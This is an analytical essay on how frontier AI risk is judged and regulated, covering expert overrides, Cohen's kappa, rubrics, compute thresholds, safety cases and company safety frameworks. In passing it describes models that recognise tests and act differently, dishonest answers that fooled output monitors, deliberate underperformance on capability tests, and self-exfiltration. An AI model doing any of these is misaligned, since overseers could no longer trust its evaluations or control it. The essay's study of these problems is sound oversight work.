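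But experts may think they see broken legs where there are none. For example, a hypothetical formula is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an expert overrules it ten times. Two of these cases involve a real broken leg, and the expert is right about both. In the other eight, the formula was right six times and wrong twice. The expert has corrected four mistakes and introduced six, so the number of correct answers falls to 78. Experts who overrule a formula on yes-or-no questions improve accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases they overrule.

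Finding out whether experts should have this power therefore requires a record of every override and its result. People often notice a formula's mistakes without checking their own in the same way. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although neither he nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who did better.

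A broken leg is easy to confirm, and people agree on how it changes the prediction. The equivalent in an AI test might be discovering that the answers were in the model's training data, or that engineers had accidentally left its refusals switched on. Larkfield's dying culture only partly qualifies, because people can agree that the model suggested the remedy and still disagree about how much it helps.

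### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposite attitudes to experts. Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how they would do, even after the training school's results showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Klein had studied the commanders of fire crews, who usually considered only one course of action, imagined how it would go and changed it if they saw a problem. They could often tell how a fire would spread or when a house was about to collapse.

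Kahneman and Klein wrote their 2009 paper to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that the likely quality of an intuitive judgement depends on whether the environment is regular enough for the available signs to predict what happens, and whether the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn those regularities through practice with feedback. An expert's confidence in a judgement is not a reliable guide to its quality.

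Nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies, for example, meet both conditions. The same signs recur from baby to baby, and the nurses learn from blood tests and the baby's progress whether their judgements were right. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified a range of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital, then turned the findings into a training programme. At least part of the nurses' tacit knowledge could be written down, and it was worth writing down because they had been able to learn real signs of infection.

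An expert's intuition deserves some weight when both conditions are met, but a formula may still do better. The formula can include the same regularities that a nurse learns, and it will apply them more consistently.

### Feedback on the risks of frontier AI

The conditions give different results for different AI risks, even when the same company employs all the evaluators.

Evaluators who test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks come closest to meeting both conditions. Testers who predict that a model will break into a practice network may find out within hours whether they were right, and real attacks later provide more evidence about which abilities matter. Similar weaknesses also recur in different software. However, attackers and defenders keep changing their methods, and a new model may do things no earlier one could, so a tester's experience can quickly go out of date. The fast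 feedback also only shows whether a model can break in, and an evaluator who predicts this very well may still be poor at predicting how much damage criminals will do.

Red-teamers who attack a model's filters get even faster feedback, because they see each answer immediately. They can learn which kinds of request get through, at least until engineers patch the filters. But they also have to know whether an answer would work. A red-teamer with no training in biology may count a useless recipe as a success and learn the wrong lesson.

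Evaluators looking for models that act against their developers' wishes have a problem with the first condition. If a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it, good behaviour in the test may not predict how it behaves elsewhere. An evaluator could become very confident after hundreds of test results without learning much about the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

Evaluators get almost no feedback about catastrophic biological misuse, and the absence of a disaster is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose developers have released 30 models and none has contributed to a biological catastrophe. If each release had carried an independent 10% risk, the chance of 30 uneventful releases would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At a 5% risk per release, it would have been about 21%. The clean record is therefore some evidence against a 10% risk but is quite compatible with a 5% risk,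 which hardly anyone would accept.

Specialists can still have good judgement about parts of the biological problem. Larkfield's biologists have had years of feedback on whether remedies save cultures. Larkfield should therefore give more weight to their view that this remedy would save the culture than to their view that it would help a novice, even if they feel equally sure of both.

### Formulas without outcomes

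The lack of outcomes is just as much of a problem for a formula. Dawes reports that researchers need at least 15 or 20 cases with known outcomes for every factor before weights fitted to those outcomes do better than equal weights on new cases. A formula with five test scores would therefore need 75 to 100 AI models with known effects on biological misuse. If no catastrophe has occurred, adding more models won't help much, because there are no differences in outcomes to fit the weights to.

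Goldberg proposed imitating experts for situations in which nobody can obtain outcomes, but he could test the idea only where outcomes existed. He thought it reasonable to assume that the result would carry over, which seems doubtful for catastrophic risks. Clinicians at least sometimes find out what happened to their patients, and may learn from this which signs predict outcomes. If biologists have never had such feedback, their shared beliefs about what makes an AI model dangerous could be wrong. If so, G in Goldberg's equation would be close to zero, and a formula based on their judgements would be perfectly consistent but have little or no predictive value.

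A formula may still improve a decision by separating questions that people have mixed together. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in the 1970s over which bullets the police should use. The police wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker from shooting back, while opponents objected to the injuries it would cause. Both sides argued for particular bullets and brought in ballistics experts to back their case. The psychologists Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what they wanted a bullet to do, and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Because the policymakers couldn't agree on weights, the psychologists weighted the three equally. The bullet chosen this way had more stopping power than the existing one and was less likely to injure people, and all the parties accepted it.

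The method worked well in Denver partly because the experts could measure how bullets behave. At Larkfield, managers or a regulator could likewise decide which kinds of help matter, and the company's biologists could rate the model on each. It would then be clear whether two people disagreed about the model or about what counts as harm. The total would still be an unchecked prediction.

### Measuring agreement between assessors

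Even without data on outcomes, evaluators can measure whether different people reach the same verdicts. The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the percentage of cases on which two assessors agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this.

Suppose two assessors each judge 100 answers from an AI model and each passes 70 of them. They agree on 80: both pass 60 answers and both fail 20. Each of them also passes 10 that the other fails. If they had made their decisions independently, with no regard to what the answers contained, both would have passed an answer 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both would have failed one 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Their expected agreement by chance is therefore 0.58. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond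 chance:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance. These two assessors' agreement was just over halfway between chance and perfect.

The correction matters most when nearly every answer passes. If each assessor passes 90 of the 100 answers and they agree on 82, their agreement looks slightly better than before. But chance alone would produce agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is zero. They fail only one answer in common, and their verdicts give no sign that they recognise danger in the same way. Safety evaluators often look for rare failures, so a report that gives only the percentage of agreement can be very misleading.

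Even a kappa of 1 does not show that the assessors are right.

### Written rubrics in AI safety tests

A rubric is a set of written scoring instructions. In an AI safety test, human raters or another AI model may use one to decide whether an answer counts as a refusal, a harmless explanation or dangerous help. This makes rubric scoring the easiest part of frontier AI evaluation in which to repeat the psychologists' experiments. Researchers could give the same answers to specialists and to graders who follow the rubric.

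Outsiders can rarely do this because they don't have the materials. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a position paper addressed to a leading machine learning conference, gives the example of a developer claiming that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts. To check the claim, a reader would need the prompts, the model version, the scoring rubric and the grading procedure. Developers typically withhold the prompts and don't provide the instructions to raters or the reason for the threshold. For claims that outside red-teamers found no dangerous biological help above a threshold, the test procedure and the reasons for the threshold are almost never public.

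Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed biology rubric might help an attacker. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that a confidential panel could examine such material, and that developers who won't allow this should make weaker claims. They illustrate the proposal with a hypothetical paper that reports no dangerous level of biological help on 2,400 prompts. A panel of graders settles the scores, but by the paper's own account nobody has estimated the AI grader's error rate. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the result is due to the model or to the grader.

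The position paper also cites two studies as evidence that this worry is more than theoretical. Chouldechova and colleagues found that reported differences in attack success rates against AI systems often came from measurement choices, not from the quality of the attacks. Panfilov and colleagues found that frontier models could give dishonest answers that fooled every output-based monitor tested. A grader who checks whether an answer looks like a usable recipe may not know whether the recipe would work, whereas a specialist might. Non-specialist graders using a rubric could therefore agree very closely with one another and still not match the specialists.

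A fair comparison needs at least two specialists for each answer, because their disagreements limit how closely any rubric can match them. Suppose that two specialists agree on 80% of answers, and that each departs from an underlying consensus equally often and independently of the other. If each gives the consensus verdict with probability a, then

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.80,

so a is about 0.89. Even a perfect rubric, which always gave the consensus verdict, would match either specialist only 89% of the time. A company that demanded 95% would reject it. A rubric that matched each specialist 80% of the time would be doing about as well as a second specialist. The calculation assumes that there is a consensus to recover, which may be false if the specialists disagree about how much help is acceptable.

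Larkfield could run the comparison on 300 of its model's answers. Three biologists would judge them separately, without seeing the rubric, while two people with no laboratory experience and an AI grader applied the rubric. The company would write the rubric using the first 100 answers and measure agreement only on the other 200, much as Goldberg tested his formulas on patients whose ratings he had not used to set the weights. It should look most closely at answers on which the biologists all agree and the graders all reach the opposite verdict. One person's mistake can't explain those disagreements, and the company can use them to choose which sentences of its rubric to examine first.

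## How specific a safety standard should be

Larkfield's framework requires "robust" filters and leaves the engineers to decide what that means. The company could replace the word with a number, like the 60% line in its test plan. Whether it should do so depends partly on cost.

### When a rule is worth writing

According to Kaplow, rules typically take more effort to write than principles, because their writers have to work out the answers in advance. Principles take more effort to use, because everyone who acts under one has to work out what it requires, and so does whoever judges them afterwards. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the same question will come up.

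Suppose that a rule defining "robust" takes 400 more hours to draft than the single word did, because somebody has to study attacks, run trials and choose a number. Each later decision takes 10 hours less, because nobody has to argue about the word. After n decisions the rule has saved time if

10n > 400,

so it pays for itself after 40 decisions. If Larkfield makes 20 such decisions a year, that takes two years. If a new kind of attack makes the number useless after one year, the company has spent 400 hours to save 200. A regulator writing the same rule for ten companies like Larkfield would reach 40 decisions in about ten weeks, so it can afford rules that a single company can't.

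Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law intends if they can cheaply learn what it requires. A small developer may guess what "robust" means rather than pay for advice.

When a mistake could be catastrophic, the risk of making one matters more than the working hours involved. Suppose that following the rule, instead of judging each case separately, raises the chance of a disastrous release by one in 100,000, and that the disaster would be as bad as losing 10 million hours of work. The expected loss is 100 hours per decision, ten times what the rule saves, so the rule is never worthwhile. If the rule lowers the chance by the same amount, it makes up for its drafting time by the fourth decision. For frontier AI, the drafting time therefore matters much less than whether following the rule or judging each case separately leads to more serious mistakes.

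### Rules that cover too much or too little

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains why rules lead to mistakes. In his example, a restaurant owner puts up a sign forbidding dogs after one annoys the customers. The owner wants to prevent annoyance and uses dogs as a proxy for it. The rule is overinclusive because it keeps out a guide dog that would bother nobody, and underinclusive because it does nothing about a screaming child. Most specific rules have both faults because their writers have to use something easy to recognise in place of what they care about.

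If the owner told the waiters to ignore the sign whenever a dog is harmless, they would be judging annoyance directly, and the sign would be only a reminder. On Schauer's account, a rule has force of its own only if people follow it in at least some cases where doing so does not serve its purpose, so anyone who wants the benefits of a rule has to accept some wrong results.

Larkfield's 60% threshold has both faults. A model that saw the 200 questions during training might score 70% without being able to help anyone with a new problem. Another might score 50% and still be very good at the one thing most novices fail at.

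### Nursing homes and tax law

In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) concluded that nursing home inspectors in Australia and the United States agreed less often when their rules were more precise.

In 1987 the Australian government adopted 31 broad standards for nursing homes, including a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity. Critics dismissed them as "motherhood statements", and the Braithwaites at first agreed. They then arranged for an experienced nurse to inspect about 50 homes at the same time as the official team of two or three inspectors, without discussing the standards with the team. The nurse and the team rated each standard as met, as needing action or as needing urgent action. Their ratings for "homelike environment" matched in 88% of the homes. The total score across all 31 standards had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 would be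 perfect. Chance is unlikely to explain this agreement, because each of 12 standards was met by fewer than half of the homes.

American nursing home inspectors had more than 500 federal rules to check by 1986, and with state rules most had over a thousand. In a Wisconsin study of 20 homes, state and federal teams reported 437 failures between them and agreed on only 8%. In another study, two teams visited 13 homes together and agreed on 58% of the failures. In Tennessee, a second team found only 25% of the failures the official team had reported, although it found twice as many overall.

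The Braithwaites' explanation comes from watching 103 inspections in the two countries. Nobody can keep a thousand rules in mind, so American inspectors would form an impression that something was wrong, look for a rule to report it under, and mark most of the others as met without reading them. One team thought a home's food problems looked too serious to examine before its deadline, so it passed the home on every dietary rule. Two weeks later, a dietician failed the home on many of those rules. The long list also gave inspectors more discretion, since they could report a problem under one rule, three or none. Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards and had to explain each rating to the home's managers.

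The percentages exaggerate the difference between the countries, because the studies measured agreement differently. Suppose two teams check a home against 500 rules and each reports 20 failures, 5 of which are the same. Together they have reported 35 different failures and agree on 5, or 14%. But they also agree that the home met the other 465 rules, so by the Australian measure they agree on 470 of the 500, or 94%. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.22, which is still poor. The American inspectors probably did agree less than the Australians, but the difference was smaller than the gap between 8% and 88%.

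Breadth was only one reason the Australian standards worked. In a wider survey, 93% of the homes' directors of nursing had attended a course on them. The Braithwaites also suspected that inspectors from different states disagreed seriously, but their study did not measure this. Larkfield can't expect the same agreement about "robust" if its engineers, red team and a regulator have never discussed cases together.

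In *Making tax law more certain*, John Braithwaite later proposed a way to combine principles and rules in tax law. He accepts that rules can give certainty in simple, stable fields. For complex, changing ones, he recommends making a few broad principles binding, including one against tax avoidance, and writing rules as examples of how those principles apply to common transactions. If a rule and a principle conflicted, the principle would prevail.

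Binding principles would deal with people who follow the rules but defeat their purpose. If Larkfield trained its model to do badly on the 200 questions, the model would pass the test, but the company would still violate a binding principle against giving novices meaningful help. But an honest company with a score of 58% could not rely on its result either. The proposal gives certainty only if companies and judges understand the principles in much the same way. Braithwaite recognises this difficulty and also discusses what to do if judges go back to putting the rules first.

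### The case for rules

In 1927 the US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that drivers at a railway crossing must stop and get out to look if they can't otherwise be sure that no train is coming. His successor, Benjamin Cardozo, objected in 1934 that a train might arrive while the driver was walking back to the car. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide for law students, suggests Holmes might have replied that Cardozo had found only exceptions, and that a rule is more predictable than a jury.

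Specific rules are predictable, so an AI developer can plan tests and safeguards months before a model is ready. They also make it easier to treat companies equally, because two models with the same score get the same result even if one company has better lawyers. Specific rules are easier to enforce too, since a regulator need only show, for example, that a model scored 61% and lacked the required safeguards, whereas enforcing a standard like "robust" requires winning an argument with engineers who know far more about the model.

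Rules also limit self-serving interpretations. Managers who want to release a model can sincerely persuade themselves that its filters are "adequate", but they will find it much harder to believe that a result of 61 is within a limit of 60. They may still choose easier test questions.

Whether to use a specific rule depends as much on who would decide without it as on how often the rule is wrong. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in 8 cases out of 100, disinterested experts with plenty of time are wrong in 4, and managers under pressure to release are wrong in 15. The experts should judge each case if they are available, but even this crude rule is better than leaving the decisions to the managers.

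### Training compute as a measure of danger

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For most language models, it is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and outsiders can estimate it from the chips used and the time taken. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk".

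The line is easy to apply, but two well-known models show how loosely compute tracks ability. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 after training its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 that December. It uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

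6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

Llama is well above the line and DeepSeek-V3 is at about a third of it, but DeepSeek reported that V3 did better than Llama on most benchmarks. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made from V3 with comparatively little further training. The company reported that R1 was about as good at mathematics and programming as o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. If the line is meant to identify models as capable as o1, it wrongly includes Llama and excludes R1.

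Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10²⁴ would catch R1, but also more of the weaker models. It would need lowering again as developers found ways to get the same ability from less computation. Compute also doesn't measure a model's safeguards. These faults matter less if the threshold only determines which models evaluators examine more closely, because a model caught wrongly then gets an unnecessary evaluation rather than a ban. Missing a model that should have been caught is still serious, unless evaluators have another reason to look at it.

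Experts largely agree with this limited use. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to a network that advises the OECD. Participants disagreed about what role compute thresholds should play, but widely agreed that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a model's risk is unacceptable.

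They generally wanted different thresholds for different decisions, such as when to examine a model more closely, add safeguards, pause development or permit release. They also thought that neither companies nor governments should set the thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to check them. One concern was that companies, wanting to stay below a threshold, might underestimate risks, deliberately or not. Most wanted companies to announce publicly when a model had crossed a threshold, but they did not agree on what else the company should do.

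The experts agreed much more about what a good threshold is like than about how to choose one. They reached no consensus on how to justify particular thresholds or how many levels there should be. The survey had no direct question about whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and its designers acknowledge that the questions may have implied that they are. Some participants still doubted that thresholds are suitable, because the methods for measuring risk are so poor.

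### Principles first and rules later

Jonas Schuett, who led the survey, had already written *From Principles to Rules* with other colleagues. The paper recommends that policymakers first require frontier AI developers to follow broad safety principles, while regulators and outside parties closely check how they do it. It also recommends that governments urgently train and recruit people who can do this checking. The requirements should then probably become more specific over time.

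Schuett and colleagues argue that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and changing quickly. Many safety practices are new, and developers are in the best position to improve them, so a detailed rule written today could force developers to keep using a poor method. Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information but are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires.

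They say that anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules. The assumptions therefore suggest that a rule becomes more attractive once evaluators understand a risk, their methods have stopped changing every few months, and the regulator employs people who could write a good one. Some requirements may meet these conditions before others. A deadline for reporting serious incidents could be a rule today, because checking compliance doesn't require a theory of AI risk. A numerical threshold for "robust" could wait until red teams agree on how to measure it.

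The recommendation depends heavily on close oversight, because Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. If the regulator has too few experts to challenge a developer's interpretation of a principle, the developer is in practice regulating itself, and a crude rule might be better. Judging whether a company's filters are adequate may also take nearly as much expertise as writing a rule for them. A government that adopts the principles now but delays hiring the experts would have the weakest part of the plan, the principles, without the oversight meant to correct for their weakness.

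### Safety cases

A government can also require the developer to write a safety case, like the one Larkfield's chief executive signed, and have an expert assessor judge it. The written standard requires a convincing argument but leaves its content to the developer, who knows the system best. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry.

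A safety case has an overall claim supported by more specific claims. Each specific claim needs evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports it. Larkfield's overall claim might be that releasing its model will not give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The figures below are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The filters stop nearly all dangerous requests. | Red-teamers got through once in 1,000 attempts. | They used the methods that real attackers would use. |
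| Monitoring stops people who keep trying. | In a trial, staff closed each account within 20 dangerous requests. | Attackers can't easily open new accounts. |
| Nobody can get a copy without filters. | Hired intruders failed to steal the weights. | They were as skilled as the likely thieves. |

These filters would satisfy a rule that attackers must succeed in fewer than one attempt in 500. But if each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. Someone who loses their account after 20 attempts has only about a 2% chance. The filters are therefore good enough only if monitoring closes attackers' accounts quickly and attackers can't easily open new ones. An assessor who found that one person could open 50 accounts, and so make 1,000 attempts, would reject the case even though every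 test result in it was accurate.

A safety case can miss a fatal danger when nobody examines its argument properly. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod in the years before the accident. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's report for the government, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

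Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but the ministry's team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, accepted the work anyway. A safety case written by the developer and approved by an outsider is therefore not enough if both already believe the system is safe. AI developers could easily make the same mistake about a new model if none of their earlier models has caused a disaster.

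Safety engineers call this "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues fear that safety cases for frontier AI could become another example of it. Their main criticism is that these cases focus on release. The developer trains a model, tests it and then argues that the tests found nothing unacceptable. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the safety case before training, record decisions such as changing the training to limit what a model can do with dangerous biology, and keep revising the case until they withdraw the model. They also criticise one published template for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two.

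The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers can often calculate how a change to a part will affect an engine, whereas AI developers usually have to train a model to find out what it can do. Their early decisions are therefore weaker evidence of safety. But starting early also helps because a company that discovers a problem before training can still change its plans cheaply. Once it has paid for the finished model, it has a strong reason to explain the problem away.

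The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that safety cases distort people's thinking, and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. People who have to defend the claim that a model is safe may well stop looking for reasons to doubt it, as happened with the Nimrod. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That is good practice, but a company under pressure to release a model may not follow it, so the assessor needs access to unfavourable results as well as the finished argument.

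In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs can continue. This would answer part of the criticism, because an assessor could object while the developer could still change the training. But it would make the assessor's task harder, because nobody can test the finished model during the run. The safety case would have to rely on tests of unfinished versions, predictions of what further training will add, and evidence that the developer can contain the model in the meantime. Each day of waiting would cost the developer money, so the assessor would be under pressure to accept a weak prediction unless the standard specified in advance which gaps in the argument must stop the run.

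## What current frontier AI standards leave to judgement

By late 2026, most leading AI developers had their own safety frameworks and also had to follow a European code of practice and a Californian law. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These texts contain many rules, mostly about procedure, such as how many days a company has to report an incident. The decision to release a model depends more on how dangerous it is and how much protection is enough, and on both questions the texts mostly offer principles.

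Companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, its fifth version that year. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

### Thresholds in words and numbers

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold much like Larkfield's. Anthropic's covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers models that give similar people "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI specifies that the comparison is with the tools available in 2021.

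OpenAI compares new models with the tools of 2021, and the choice of date makes a big difference. Suppose novices can complete 10% of the steps in a difficult procedure with 2021 tools, 35% with last year's AI models and 40% with a new one. The new model adds 30 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 5 over last year's models. A developer that compared each model with the previous one could report small increases for years while the total became very large. OpenAI's fixed date prevents this, but somebody still has to decide whether 30 points is "meaningful".

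Both companies use numbers in their thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast and automated research is plausibly a major reason. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computation each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so their effective scale grows 9-fold. At double the rate, two years' growth would fit into one, and effective scale would grow 81-fold (9²).

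Anthropic has had to clarify this threshold twice since February 2026. The original text referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers could have taken to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April the company explained that it meant progress itself. Then people asked what would happen if AI sped up research while something else slowed it down. For example, a chip shortage might have cut growth from 9-fold to 3-fold a year if AI had not kept it at 9-fold. Two years of 3-fold growth equal one year of 9-fold growth, so AI would have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would otherwise have been, even though progress was no faster than before. In July Anthropic decided that such a case would not count, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Hart had warned that people who write rules can't foresee every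 combination of facts, and one that this threshold's writers had not dealt with came up within five months. Applying the current version still requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for the same danger is met if an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, for several months running. A "superhuman research-scientist agent" would also meet it. The companies measure progress differently, so their numbers are not strictly comparable, but a threefold acceleration could well cross Anthropic's twofold threshold and not OpenAI's. Nothing about the danger makes a factor of two obviously better than a factor of five.

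The frameworks also cover different dangers. OpenAI has thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's policy has none. If a model could break into many well-defended systems by itself, OpenAI might therefore have to halt development, while the same model might not cross any threshold in Anthropic's policy. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Google DeepMind is the only one of twelve developers to cover all four of weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research.

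### Evidence and response

OpenAI first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores set in advance, like Larkfield's 60% line. The finding depends on these scores and on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a high score alone doesn't decide it. OpenAI's internal advisory group can also ask for deeper studies, such as red-teaming by experts or laboratory trials. If every score is below its line, the group "may conclude" that the model has not reached the capability threshold, but it doesn't have to.

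This is a reasonable way to use a number, because when a model scores low, experts can still consider something that the test missed. But the group may also decide, without first consulting independent experts, that a model with a high score is below the threshold, which is the decision that commercial pressure favours. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so somebody could at least count how often the group overrides the tests and in which direction.

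Anthropic relies on argument instead of set scores. For its novice threshold, it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The company says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it recognises that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. The strong argument is only a recommendation, addressed to the whole industry. Anthropic itself promises to keep its protections against misuse and theft at least as strong as they are now, and it expects, but doesn't guarantee, that it will meet the recommendation too.

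OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model with High capability. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the sections on safeguards for including almost nothing about how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

For Critical capability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the 2025 text does not contain that standard, so OpenAI can end the halt by writing one. This gap became important in August 2026, when the company had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have Critical capability in cyberattacks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described new security and monitoring requirements and said it needed an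 approach that went beyond the existing framework. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a model to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before release. Reviewers ask whether the protections are "sufficient" for what the model can do and what it has access to, so the new process still relies on judgement and requires it at more stages.

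Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Since February 2025, it has promised not to publicly release a model that reaches any of these levels until one of its governance bodies has found the safety case adequate.

OpenAI and Anthropic also make some of their promises depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must say publicly that it is doing so, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but they may not prevent a general decline. Suppose that five developers have filters that stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a sixth releases a similar model with filters that stop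 80%. If all five had OpenAI's clause, each could weaken its filters to 81%, arguing that attackers will use the sixth company's model anyway. Each argument might be correct, but all five developers would end up with filters barely better than those of the least careful one.

### Laws that enforce a developer's own words

California's SB 53 applies most fully to developers that have used at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that such a company must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects its weights and works with outsiders. It must then comply with that framework, and can be liable for up to $1 million for each violation. The law determines which subjects the framework covers, but the company decides what commitments it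 will be held to.

This gives companies a reason to be vague. Suppose one company promises filters that stop at least 499 in 500 attacks, another promises "appropriate" filters, and both companies' filters stop 480 in 500. The first has violated its framework, while the second can argue that it has not. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer the second wording. However, companies also have a reputational reason to be specific, and the law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks, which may leave less room for words like "appropriate".

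Companies can also put their legal promises in a separate document. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and in May 2026 OpenAI published an equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own approach. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the two OpenAI documents may use different definitions of catastrophic risk. The Preparedness Framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

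Separating the documents may make companies more willing to set ambitious goals, because missing one would not automatically lead to a fine. But an outsider who reads a promise in the voluntary document can't assume anyone will enforce it. It is still unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53.

The European Union's Code of Practice is more demanding about content. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer should proceed with a model only if it has determined that the "systemic risks" are acceptable, using criteria that the developer itself defines and justifies. The developer must at least protect the model's weights against non-state outsiders and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company.

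Where the Code is vague, it sometimes adds a number as guidance. For example, it says evaluators should have "adequate" time with a model before release, and recommends at least 20 business days. This resembles John Braithwaite's proposal for tax law, in which specific rules illustrate a broad principle. A company that allowed 15 days would not automatically breach the Code, but it would have to explain why 15 were adequate.

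Incident-reporting deadlines are the clearest rules in any of these laws. The Code allows 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 for a death. California allows 15 days for most critical incidents but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. Someone still has to decide what makes a breach "serious".

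The table summarises the main texts.

| Text | What triggers a duty | Evidence | What must follow | Words that need judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Four thresholds, including significant help with weapons | The company's risk analysis, which it publishes every three to six months | Protections at least as strong as today's for weapons risks; other plans for other risks | "Significantly", "strong argument" |
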